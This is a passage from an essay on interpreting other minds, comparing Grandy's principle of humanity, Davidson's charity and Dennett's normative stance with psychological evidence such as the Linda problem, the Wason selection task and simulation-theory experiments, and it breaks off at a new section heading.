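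The formula is too weak. Whatever beliefs we attribute to Karl, some rule leads from his evidence to those beliefs and from our evidence to ours. One such rule is to follow Laplace unless you have lived exactly Karl's life, in which case you should believe that swans are made of tin. To exclude this rule, we have to require M to be a reasonable method and V to be a reasonable set of values. Lewis would probably accept the addition, since he appeals to "our notions of reason" in the same passage. But then the principle depends on our standards of good reasoning as well as on the facts about Karl's past. Lewis didn't mind that we would be relying on our own opinion of what Karl ought to believe, and asked whether it would be better to rely on an opinion we don't hold.

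Charity is one of six constraints in Lewis's paper. The other five are:

- **Rationalization:** Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his actual behaviour should have the highest expected utility of the options open to him.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to should have the attitudes that make up a convention of speaking truthfully. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and he should believe that there is one when he hears it.
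- **Generativity:** A finite and preferably simple set of rules should yield the meanings of all Karl's sentences.
- **Manifestation:** What Karl is disposed to say should normally express what he believes, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
- **Triangle:** Karl's beliefs and desires should be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker accepts. Lewis preferred to begin with everything Karl does and all the evidence he has received, use charity and rationalization to work out his beliefs and desires, and only then ask what his words mean. He thought Davidson's approach gave too much weight to language and too little to the beliefs people show in their other behavior. Lewis's order also has the advantage that charity and rationalization can apply to an agent that has no language.

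In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis added that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of a certain model, a hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state generally does in that model. Lewis argued that a faulty calculator in the same state has the same number in the register, even though the state has different effects there. Likewise, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in others of his kind, even if we would never have guessed it from Karl alone.

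This changes whom we compare Karl with. We now look for the best interpretation of agents like *him*, who need not be like us. But an interpreter may not know which agents those are. Lewis conceded that Karl's attitudes may be indeterminate if Karl belongs to several kinds, some broader than others, and it isn't clear which should count.

### The leopard that fasts

Anthropologists have to consider explicable error whenever people sincerely tell them something that seems absurd. For example, Dan Sperber reported that the Dorze of southern Ethiopia say the leopard is a Christian animal that keeps the fasts of the Ethiopian church, yet they guard their livestock as carefully on fast days as on any other day.

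An interpreter who wants the Dorze's beliefs to be true and consistent has a motive to change the translation. The word for "fast" might mean something else when the subject is a leopard, or the whole saying might be a figure of speech. But if the word has its usual meaning in every other sentence, and the Dorze insist that they mean what they say, the only reason to prefer the new translation is that it avoids attributing a mistake to them.

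Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter can ask how someone might come to accept the saying and still guard the goats, without having to interpret the saying as true. The Dorze may have learned about the leopard's religion from their elders and about its appetite from experience. People elsewhere also accept some things without acting on them. A man who sincerely says that his dead grandmother watches over the house may still lock the door at night. Sperber's own explanation was that people can accept a saying as true without having settled exactly what it means. The Dorze may also think that leopards sometimes break the fast, as other Christians do, in which case it makes sense to guard the goats.

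These explanations lead us to expect different things. If the Dorze think leopards are devout but fallible, they should regard a goat killed on a fast day as evidence of a leopard's lapse. If they have never connected the saying with their goats, they may find it odd to be asked about such a killing. The interpreter has to ask them, because she can't tell from the principle of humanity alone which explanation is right. With enough imagination, someone can invent a history that makes almost any error understandable, so we should count an error as explicable only if the agent's *actual* history explains it.

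Such cases can also support Davidson's point that we can identify error only against a background of agreement. Sperber and the Dorze, for example, agreed about which animals were leopards, which days were fast days and what it is to go without food. *Only Words Apart* describes how pragmatist philosophers of religion have used ethnographic examples in this way.

### Does Davidson's allowance for error close the gap?

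In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson suggested that an interpreter can more easily tolerate disagreement about theoretical matters than about what is evident, and about how things are than about how they look. In deciding where to allow error, she could use everything she knows about how evidence supports belief. In this respect, he wrote, the method of interpretation was "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning".

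This is very close to Grandy's view that agreement should matter in proportion to obviousness. Gibson quotes Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who think Davidson's use of charity has much more in common with the principle of humanity than his critics supposed. A follower of Davidson can give the right verdict about Paul, who has evidence about the man he is looking at and none about the man in the garden. The party example therefore doesn't show that humanity is better than the form of charity Davidson ended up with.

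Gibson argues that a difference remains. In his view, Davidson lets the interpreter use only norms, meaning standards for how people *ought* to form beliefs and make decisions. Grandy's pattern of relations can also include ways in which people regularly reason badly, at least on a reading that Gibson adopts from Ed Stein. Suppose a gambler bets on black whenever a fair roulette wheel has come up red five times in a row. He may think that black is due, or he may know that the odds haven't changed and enjoy betting against a run. The second explanation attributes no mistake to him, so an interpreter who relies only on norms should prefer it, other things being equal. But most of us have felt that black was due, and under the principle of humanity that is a good reason to think that the gambler feels the same.

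Davidson might not accept this restriction to norms. In 1973 he had already said that interpreters should allow for "the relative likelihood of various kinds of mistake". If he meant to include psychological facts, such as how often gamblers think that black is due, then he and Grandy differ very little on the roulette case.

Davidson's doubt that anyone ever believed the earth was flat is harder to reconcile with the principle of humanity. Siantonas points out that if we cared more about people's reasons than about the truth of their beliefs, we would look at the evidence the ancients had. Until they had good evidence against a flat earth, such as reports that different stars are visible from distant places, believing in one was not especially unreasonable. Aristotle argued against earlier thinkers who believed the earth was flat, and named Anaximenes, Anaxagoras and Democritus. The principle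 of humanity lets an interpreter attribute a false belief to people whose evidence made it reasonable. On this point Davidson still gave truth a weight that Grandy did not.

Davidson may have had a reason not to adopt the principle of humanity outright. Gibson discusses an objection from Hans-Johann Glock, who asks how we can put ourselves in other people's position before we understand any of their beliefs and desires, since these are part of that position. Gibson replies that Grandy's condition doesn't require us to know them in advance. We can construct several complete interpretations and compare how well each connects the agent's attitudes with one another and with the surroundings. In Paul's case, we could start with where he is looking and whom he has met, and see which interpretation fits.

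It is harder to say how an interpreter knows what *our* pattern is. If she finds out by imagining herself in Paul's place, she must already know what she would think. If she relies on a psychological theory, somebody must have interpreted many people to confirm it. Neither is a problem for someone who uses the principle of humanity as a method, since she knows her own mind fairly well and can read the psychologists. But an interpretationist who wants to explain what it is for anyone to have beliefs can't take knowledge of beliefs for granted.

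Gibson thinks the interpretationist's best option would be to argue that the pattern is part of our concepts of belief and desire, so that we don't need to discover it by interpreting people. Lewis had already proposed something similar. He drew his constraints from platitudes that everyone knows about people, and he thought these platitudes implicitly define belief and desire. They can describe bad reasoning as well as good, since everyone knows that people have to learn to beware of hasty generalisation.

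## Should we ascribe what an agent ought to think, or what we would think in its place?

When a gambler bets on black after a run of reds, an interpreter can ask what he ought to think about the wheel or what she would think in his place. Dennett named these approaches in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), in a passage that Fodor and Lepore quote in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* Under the normative principle, we attribute to a creature the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, while under the projective principle we attribute those we suppose we would have.

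Dennett defended a version of the normative principle. His favourite example was a chess computer. We usually can't predict its next move from its circuits or program, but we can work out what a good move would be and expect the computer to make it. He called this taking the intentional stance. The philosopher Stephen Stich, who became its most persistent critic, quotes Dennett's three rough rules in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981). An agent has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and biography. It has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the practical means of meeting them. And it does whatever would be rational given those beliefs and desires.

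The normative and projective principles correspond only loosely to charity and humanity, although Fodor and Lepore count charity among the normative principles and the projective principle seems very similar to humanity. Ila had good evidence that the boy was asleep under his blanket, so she ought to have believed it, although it was false. The normative principle therefore allows for explicable errors like hers. Lewis asked what Karl's life would have taught him, as a follower of Grandy would, but he also relied on our opinion of what Karl *ought* to believe. Davidson wrote, in a passage on a web page from Lander University (2005), that charity makes us treat other people as "much like ourselves in point of overall coherence and correctness", which sounds projective.

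If we always thought as we ought to, the normative and projective principles would rarely give different interpretations of other people. To compare them, we need a case where most of us reason badly.

### The Linda problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known case in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. In the version that Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011) reproduces, she majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants had to say which statement was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

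85% of them chose the second. This breaks the conjunction rule, which says that for any A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If 20 of a thousand women who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists, the first statement has a probability of 2% and the second 1.5%. Even if all 20 were feminists, the second statement would be only as probable as the first.

On the projective principle, this is easy to interpret, because the participants made a mistake that most of us feel tempted to make even after seeing the proof. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

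An interpreter who follows charity will first ask whether the participants understood the question as the experimenters did. They may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, because the other option mentions feminism. Only 5 of our thousand women fit that description, so the participants would be right to rank it as less probable. They may instead have taken "probable" to mean something like "believable, given what you've told us".

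We can test the first suggestion by showing each person only one of the statements. *Conjunction Fallacy* discusses an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, while another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates. The first group could not have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because their statement didn't mention an invasion.

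Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reports a similar result from Tversky and Kahneman. When a personality profile made someone seem unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people judged him moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. They seem to have averaged the two likelihoods. For example, if he has a 10% chance of being a lawyer and an 80% chance of being a Republican, the average is 45%, but his chance of being both can't be more than 10%.

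The suggestion about "probable" is more plausible. Far fewer people break the conjunction rule when they are asked how many people out of a hundred fit each description. This could be because "probable" is ambiguous and "how many" isn't, or because counting people helps us notice that one group contains the other. Tversky and Kahneman also asked participants to choose which statement about Linda to bet on for a $10 prize. Just over half still chose the feminist bank teller, even though winning depended on the statement being true rather than believable.

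So ambiguity may explain some of the 85%, but probably not all of it. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that fewer people made the mistake when they were offered a small payment for a correct answer, and fewer still when they could talk to other participants first. An interpreter is right to look for another reading before attributing a mistake to anyone. But if she kept looking after all these experiments, because nobody *ought* to think such a thing, she would misunderstand a lot of people.

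### Can we describe a mistake at all?

Dennett was reluctant to attribute irrational beliefs because he thought words like "believes" and "wants" get their meaning from the assumption that the agent is rational. When someone contradicts himself, we can say either that he doesn't mean what he says or that his beliefs are irrational. Dennett thought neither account was stable, and that "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". If a person's irrationality is severe enough, he thought, we have to stop talking about the person's beliefs and explain him as a broken mechanism.

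Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. On Dennett's account, we should first look for a belief or desire that would make this reasonable. Perhaps the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or perhaps he is a thief. But we assume straight away that he isn't very good at sums. This explanation is coherent, and we use ones like it every day.

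Dennett's claim is more plausible if we ask exactly what the boy believes. Suppose he owed 25 cents in change and gave 23. He may not believe that a dollar minus 75 cents is 23 cents, since he might say 25 if someone asked him a moment later. He may not believe he gave the right change either, since he may not have thought about it. It can be quite unclear which false belief to attribute to someone who has made a slip. But Stich doesn't need to identify one. "He got the sum wrong" is a good explanation in terms of what the boy was trying to do, and it gives us reason to count our change next time.

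Some mistakes are also much more stable than the boy's. In the selection task, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants see four half-covered cards. Two show only their left half, one with a circle and one without. The other two show only their right half, again one with a circle and one without. Participants must say which cards to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is the card with a circle on the left and the card with no circle on the right, since only these could break the rule. Of 128 university students in one group, five got it right.

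Many people choose only the card with the circle on the left. When the experimenters asked them to unmask the other crucial card and they found a circle on its left, many agreed that the card broke the rule but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. Stich argues that they understood the task and reasoned badly. It is hard to find a charitable reading of their words that also makes sense of this reply. But 22 out of 24 people chose correctly when the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, so people can apply a rule of this form when the subject is familiar.

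We can even use mistakes to make predictions. Fodor and Lepore mention a chess player who always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. We can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. They also point out that if people drew an obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87% of the time, knowing their beliefs would still help us predict what they do. Dennett had argued that unless we assume an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, we can't rule out its doing something utterly stupid. That is true, but we can predict people's behavior well without ruling it out.

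### Oscar and Otto

According to Stich, we interpret other people by measuring them against ourselves. His example is two factory workers who both fail to draw a conclusion that follows from their beliefs.

Oscar is an engineer who must stop any operation that might cause an explosion. He had data that logically implied a certain equation, and every competent engineer knows that this equation indicates danger. But nobody knew that the data implied it until six months after the factory blew up, when a professor at Cambridge proved a new theorem. Otto had a list of instructions to memorise, one of which was to order an evacuation if the red light flashed. He memorised the list and saw the light flash, but he says it never occurred to him to order an evacuation.

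We excuse Oscar, but we don't believe Otto and suspect that he was asleep, never learned the list or had some sinister motive. Perfect rationality can't be the standard, because both men fell short of it. Stich thinks we judge them differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's. He concludes that strange mistakes make us look for hidden beliefs and motives, as Dennett claimed, but that Dennett was wrong about familiar ones.

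This fits our judgements about human beings very well. But the two verdicts depend on what is easy for human beings, and they might be reversed for another kind of agent. Suppose an agent proves difficult theorems instantly but often fails to apply a rule it has stored. If it missed the equation, we should suspect a hidden motive, and if it ignored the red light, we should probably accept its excuse. An interpreter who relied on what she could imagine doing herself would get both cases wrong. She needs to know how hard a conclusion is for the agent in question, and she may have to study the agent to find out.

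### How much rationality is enough?

Dennett sometimes took a less strict view, suggesting that since nobody is perfectly rational, we might describe each agent by the inferences it actually makes. A perfectly rational agent would make every valid inference, and a real agent makes fewer, but it has to make some. However, he worried that setting a permissible amount of error would be like adding a rule to chess that allows up to *k* illegal moves per game.

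The comparison weakens his argument. Two children who each move a knight wrongly once are still playing chess, though badly, but they would not be if they moved the pieces entirely at random. We can tell these cases apart without an exact value of *k*. Dennett later accepted that what we learn about people's actual beliefs and desires can correct our attributions, though he insisted that this was "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

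In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) developed a lower standard. An agent with beliefs and desires must make *some* of the sound inferences that seem useful to it, but it need not make all of them, and no finite agent could. For example, checking a hundred independent sentences for consistency with a truth table requires 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion rows per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

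Cherniak's minimal rationality condition doesn't specify which inferences an agent must make, so it allows for agents whose mistakes are very different from ours but gives an interpreter little guidance. If an agent fails to draw a conclusion, the interpreter can't tell from the condition whether she has found a gap in its reasoning or misunderstood its beliefs.

Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, offer more practical advice. They distinguish five versions of charity, from weakest to strongest. The first is that we shouldn't assume in advance that people are irrational. The second is that we shouldn't give special weight in advance to the interpretation that they are. The third is that we shouldn't judge people irrational without an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they go wrong. They argue that the stronger versions would stop us from understanding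 human behaviour and from helping people to reason better, and they support a moderate principle that allows justified judgements of irrationality.

The explanation by resemblance is the sort of account that Thagard and Nisbett require. It identifies what people are doing instead of applying the conjunction rule, and it predicts which other conjunctions they will overrate. Their requirement also suits unfamiliar agents, because the account has to be true of the agent but doesn't have to describe anything we do.

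### What ought a rat or a frog to believe?

Dennett thought we could interpret creatures on another planet, however different they were from us, as long as they had evolved by natural selection. His argument seems to be that creatures with mostly false beliefs would have died out, so we can assume that any survivors mostly believe what they should.

Stich's reply relies partly on experiments by the psychologist John Garcia, who gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode the rats avoided that flavour, as if they believed it had poisoned them. Suppose only one illness in ten in the wild comes from food. A rat that always blames its last unusual meal will be wrong nine times out of ten, but these mistakes only make it miss a few harmless meals. When the food really is to blame, avoiding it may save the rat's life. Natural selection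 can therefore favour a habit that mostly produces false beliefs.

A charitable interpreter could reply that perhaps the rat believes only that the food *might* be dangerous, which is true, and sensibly avoids the risk. As with the two boxes, we can explain the same choice by a strong belief or by a strong desire. Still, Stich is right that natural selection doesn't guarantee true beliefs. Fodor and Lepore add that even if it did, this would show only that creatures that evolved in a certain way have mostly true beliefs, not that *any* agent with beliefs must.

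The normative principle also assumes that we know what an agent ought to believe. Stich asks whether a frog with a fly passing to its right ought to believe that there is an insect there, that there is food there, or that if it flicks out its tongue it will get something nice to eat. Logic doesn't help us choose, since the three beliefs are equally consistent and may all be true. He raises the same difficulty about desires by asking whether the frog ought to want as many offspring as possible. It isn't much easier to say whether William James ought to have believed in a personal God.

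This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes rationality alone will settle what an agent thinks. It is less serious for someone who only wants to predict where the frog's tongue will go, because all three beliefs predict the same thing.

### Unfamiliar mistakes and unfamiliar senses

Suppose we meet an agent that never breaks the conjunction rule but cannot access anything it learned on odd-numbered dates when the date is even. It learns on the 1st that a bridge has collapsed, walks to the bridge on the 2nd, and takes the long way round on the 3rd.

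Another agent can sense magnetic fields. Whenever it crosses a certain bare floor, it steps around the spot where a magnet lies under the boards.

The table compares what an interpreter would conclude if she followed each principle before she knew anything special about the agent.

| Case | Normative principle | Projective principle |
|---|---|---|
| A person says Linda is more probably a feminist bank teller | The person understood the question differently | The person made a familiar mistake |
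| The agent with the odd memory is about to answer the Linda problem | It will say "bank teller" (correct) | It will say "feminist bank teller" (wrong) |
| The same agent walks to the collapsed bridge | It thinks the bridge is open, or wants to see the ruins | The same, since none of us forgets things like this |
| The agent with the magnetic sense steps around a bare spot | It has detected something | It has a habit or a superstition |

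The normative principle does better on the Linda problem when the agent doesn't share our weakness. Neither principle does well in the bridge case. An interpreter who can't imagine making the mistake will look just as hard for hidden beliefs and motives as one who thinks the agent couldn't have made it. To find the right explanation, she has to notice that the agent loses everything it learned on the 1st when the 2nd comes, including things unrelated to bridges. Once she knows how its memory works, she can explain the mistake. She can then attribute it to the agent on the intelligibility reading of humanity, but she still has no reason to on the similarity reading.

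For the agent with the magnetic sense, the normative principle works only because Dennett's rule mentions the agent's own senses. An interpreter who doesn't know about this sense has no more reason to think the agent ought to believe something about that spot than to think she would believe it in the agent's place. If she does know, she can also use the projective principle, by imagining that she could feel the magnet. How well people can imagine being someone else in this way is an experimental question. She can't use either principle to work out whether the agent believes that there is a magnet, a pull, or a patch of bad floor.

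### Minds our sentences do not fit

Stich's *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983) gives a detailed account of how we choose among such descriptions. If I say that Fido believes the squirrel is up the oak tree, I am saying that Fido is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead me to say, sincerely, "The squirrel is up the oak tree." The states can be similar in how they interact with perception, reasoning and action, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. The conversation determines which kinds of similarity matter, and how much.

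This explains why we often give conflicting answers about animals. If someone asks why Fido is barking at the tree, we naturally say he believes the squirrel is up there. But Fido would also bark at a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and he doesn't know that squirrels are animals. Once someone points this out, we are less sure that he has any belief about *squirrels*. Stich had earlier concluded from such conflicts, in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?", that the question was moot. He now thought that the same sentence about Fido could be true in one conversation and false in another.

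More surprisingly, the account implies that as an agent becomes less like us, fewer of our sentences can describe its beliefs, until none can. Stich imagines a series of people whose reasoning is progressively more abnormal. We readily describe the beliefs of the first few in ordinary English. By the end of the series, someone may sincerely repeat a familiar sentence but draw such strange conclusions from it that we can't say what he believes.

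*A Content Theory of Belief* replies to Davidson's view that we have no reason to attribute beliefs to anyone we can't interpret. It describes a line of people, each with nearly the same beliefs as the next, with us at one end and someone we can't interpret at the other. There is no obvious point at which people in the line stop having beliefs. The person at the far end may be a descendant of ours who has better science and copes with the world more successfully than we do. It would be "perverse parochialism" to deny that such people have a way of understanding the world just because we can't put it into words.

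On this reply, we lack a description because our vocabulary is limited. The person at the far end can still have states that, like beliefs and desires, respond to what he perceives and guide what he does. An interpreter can sometimes extend her vocabulary to describe them. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that in certain rituals the Nuer of southern Sudan say that a cucumber is an ox. Stich suggests that an anthropologist who finds no good English equivalent for a belief can keep the speakers' own words and explain at length how they connect with the rest of what the speakers think and do.

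Fodor and Lepore have another objection to making belief depend on the interpreter's words. A three-year-old hears his father talking about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and realises that his father has beliefs the child can't understand or express. The child is obviously right, but if "Father believes something about this" meant that his father was in a state that would normally lead the *child* to say something about it, the child would be contradicting himself, because no state would lead him to say it. They argue that what someone can believe can't depend on what somebody else is able to say.

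This is a strong objection to the projective principle as an account of what beliefs are. Stich could answer that the child should imagine what he would say after learning the theory, as Stich thinks we do when we report future scientists' beliefs in their own terms. That answer may work for the father's philosophy, but it is less convincing for an agent whose reasoning we could never learn to share.

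Someone who uses projection only as a method can accept the objection and still learn from Stich's account that she doesn't have to choose the nearest English sentence when none fits an agent well. If she says that the agent on the bare floor believes there is a magnet under the boards, she will expect it to know that nails would stick to that spot. If she says only that the field puts it into a state that makes it step aside, she will have to find out whether it knows this about nails.

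## How well does projecting from ourselves work when others differ from us?

To guess a chess opponent's next move, we often imagine being in her place and choose a move. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986 that people work out one another's thoughts largely in this way, and Alvin Goldman developed the idea in "Interpretation Psychologized" (1989). The idea, now called simulation theory, turns the projective principle into a claim about how interpreters actually think.

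Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, quotes Gordon's example of imagining footsteps in your basement. You pretend this is true, leave your other beliefs and desires unchanged, and see what you decide to do. To predict someone else's decision, you also adjust for the ways you know they differ from you. You then reason to a decision and attribute it to them, without acting on it yourself.

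The main rival view is that people rely on general knowledge of how minds work, most of it unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate its behaviour from aerodynamics or build a model and test it. Someone simulating another person doesn't have to build a model, because she uses her own mind as one.

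According to Goldman, projection should work if the interpreter's reasoning is relevantly similar to the other person's and starts from relevantly similar beliefs and desires. She will then reach the right answer without knowing how the reasoning works. But she may be wrong about what the other person believes, or she may be right and still fail to set aside what she knows herself. And if the other person's mind works differently from hers, even perfect information about his beliefs won't be enough. In Heal's example, someone has taken a drug, and you have to know what it does because you can't work out its effects by pretending that you have taken it too.

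Dennett thought that all simulation depends on knowledge of the thing simulated. If he pretended to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagined would depend on his knowledge of physics, and he thought the same was true of pretending to have another person's beliefs. Heal and Goldman replied that other people, unlike bridges, are similar to us. Frank Jackson objected that an interpreter must then assume this similarity, and that the assumption is already a piece of theory. One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people need to be similar for simulation to work, but the interpreter doesn't need to know that they are, just as salt can dissolve without knowing any chemistry.

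That answer adequately explains why simulation succeeds among human beings. But an interpreter who has just met an unfamiliar agent has to decide whether to trust her simulation of it, and for that she does need evidence that the agent is similar to her.

Simulation theory could be true whatever beliefs and desires are. Goldman himself doubted that it could explain what they are, because someone who simulates other people takes her own mental states for granted. The theory doesn't rule out charity either. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends a version of Wilson's principle that he thinks is compatible with simulation. Experiments on simulation are more useful for finding out how far an interpreter can rely on it than for settling what beliefs and desires are or whether charity is right.

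### Starting from our own point of view

Davies describes a well-known experiment in which a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds say Maxi will look in the box. Children of three or four tend to point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Simulation theorists think the younger children can't yet imagine being someone who knows less than they do.

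Adults can imagine a perspective that differs from their own, but they often don't adjust far enough. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) gave 70 students stories about a man named Tom who leaves messages on answering machines. In one message to his friend Steve, Tom says that Steve has to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Some students had read that Tom loved the show, and others that he hated it, which makes the message sarcastic. Steve doesn't know what Tom thought of the show and hears only the message, in a rather flat voice.

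The students who judged what Tom *meant* gave average scores of 0.61 after the bad events and −0.52 after the good ones, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Other students judged how the listener would *take* the messages, and their averages were 0.34 and −0.27. The listener hears the same recording in both cases, so the second pair of averages should be equal. The students made some allowance for the listener's ignorance, but the difference between the averages shrank by less than half.

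A second experiment, with 96 students, tested whether the adjustment takes time. Students who had three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66% of the time after bad events and 28% of the time after good ones. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The hurried students also took longer to answer that the listener would disagree with them (about 1.0 seconds) than that he would agree (about 0.8). Epley and colleagues conclude that we start from our own view and move away from it in steps, stopping once an answer seems plausible.

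The effect of hurrying also shows why an interpretationist shouldn't identify what someone thinks with what people would say he thinks, because Steve's opinion of the message doesn't depend on how long a student had to guess it. Interpretationists usually appeal to the *best* interpretation instead, and no experiment on ordinary interpreters can establish what makes an interpretation best.

A reward for accuracy seems to help, as more time does. In a third experiment, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. The average estimate was 64.8%, but it fell to 54.4% among students who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer. That is much closer to the result of an earlier test, in which people who didn't know which drink was which were right half the time. But guessing would also produce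 that result, so the prize may have made the students think harder about chance rather than about what other people can taste.

In these experiments, students judged people much like themselves and knew exactly what the difference was. Steve hadn't read the story, and the other tasters didn't know which cola was which. Even with plenty of time and the promise of a large reward, an interpreter of an unfamiliar agent might not know what to adjust for.

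Sometimes we know how another person's situation differs from ours and still misjudge their reactions. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) reports that people who don't own it fail to appreciate this. For example, a woman buying a lamp knows that it belongs to the seller, but imagining that it is hers doesn't make her as attached to it as he is. She may offer too little and decide that he is greedy.

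Starting from our own view is still a sensible habit among people who live together. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that we treat whatever we take to be a fact as available to everyone until something goes wrong. If a man steps aside, we assume he did so because there was a puddle. We have to consider what he knew only if he walks straight into it while looking at his phone. In a small group with shared surroundings, such corrections would be few and easy. Gordon expects people from distant cultures to need far more of them. He bases this argument on evolution and efficiency rather than experiments, but the same reasoning suggests that an agent with different senses and needs would require even more corrections.

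Epley and colleagues suspect that when people judge members of a radically different group, they may rely on a stereotype instead of starting from themselves, because their own perspective seems irrelevant. If so, better simulation won't correct our mistakes about very unfamiliar agents, since we may not be simulating them.

### Mistakes that we would not make ourselves

If we used only our own minds as models of other people, we would generally err by seeing them as more like us than they are. Saxe argues in *Against simulation* (2005) that many of our mistakes don't fit this pattern.

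In one of Saxe's examples, a child and an adult sit in front of two dishes of beads. The round dish contains red and green beads, and the square one contains only yellow beads. Both watch as a hidden bead is moved from the round dish into a bag, but only the child knows it is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, the great majority of four-year-olds say red, and none say yellow. A child who projected her own knowledge would say green, and one who successfully imagined being the adult would say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe's explanation is that children of this age believe anyone who is ignorant about something must be wrong about it.

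Adults also have false beliefs about how other people think. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. On average, people took as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but they expected their spouses to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

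*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* disputes several such examples. A simulation theorist could say, for instance, that each wife imagined her husband's position correctly but overestimated his vanity. But she would then be relying on a general belief about how vain other people are, as the rival theory predicts. Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and general knowledge, though nobody has established how much they use each.

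Saxe also thinks that we usually expect other people to be more rational than they are. In her view, Tversky and Kahneman's experiments became famous because the results were so different from what we confidently expect. This complicates the Linda problem. An interpreter who is tempted by the wrong answer but still surprised that most people give it must have been predicting from an idealised picture of human reasoning, probably including her own.

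We can be wrong about what we would think in someone else's place. An interpreter can correct for this by attempting a problem herself before she reads the solution.

### What infants expect of a moving ball

Another way to interpret behaviour is to assume that it is an efficient means to some goal. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, found signs of this assumption in infants watching simple computer animations. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, describes the method and later results.

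The infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the ball either making the same jump, with nothing in its way, or going straight to the second ball. Infants usually look longer at what they don't expect. The 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump, even though it was the more familiar movement, and 9-month-olds did the same in a later study.

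To test whether jumping over nothing is simply more interesting to watch, the experimenters first showed other infants a ball jumping with the obstacle behind it, where it blocked nothing, and then showed them the same two events. These infants did not look longer at the jump. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether the original jump had been a sensible way of reaching the other ball.

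Infants can also identify a goal that nobody reaches. In another animation, a large ball follows a small one, takes a detour around a gap too narrow for it, and continues in the same direction. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They also looked longer if the small ball stopped and the large one went past it. Csibra reports that Wagner and Carey replicated this finding.

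Nine-month-olds can attribute a goal to a ball that jumps over a wall, even though they can't jump over walls themselves and the ball has no face or limbs. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) concludes that infants' reasoning of this kind isn't restricted to people or animals, and applies to whatever behaves in accordance with its principles. An interpreter who assumes that an agent acts efficiently therefore needs to resemble the agent much less than one who asks what she would do in its place.

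She also learns less. Csibra thinks infants may connect a movement, its surroundings and its result without attributing any beliefs or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to an old joke. The chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, or it crossed because it *wanted* to be on the other side. Only the second answer attributes a state of mind. To explain a chicken that crosses because it wrongly thinks there is corn on the other side, we also need to attribute a false belief to it.

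The assumption is also hard to refute. If a ball jumps while it is behind a screen, infants seem to infer that the screen is hiding an obstacle, according to *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*. This is often a good inference, but we reason the same way when we find a hidden motive for the boy who gave Stich the wrong change. As with Oscar and Otto, the inference also depends on what the agent finds difficult. If a ball hops more easily than it rolls, its jump can be explained without an obstacle.

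### Reasoning backwards from a plan

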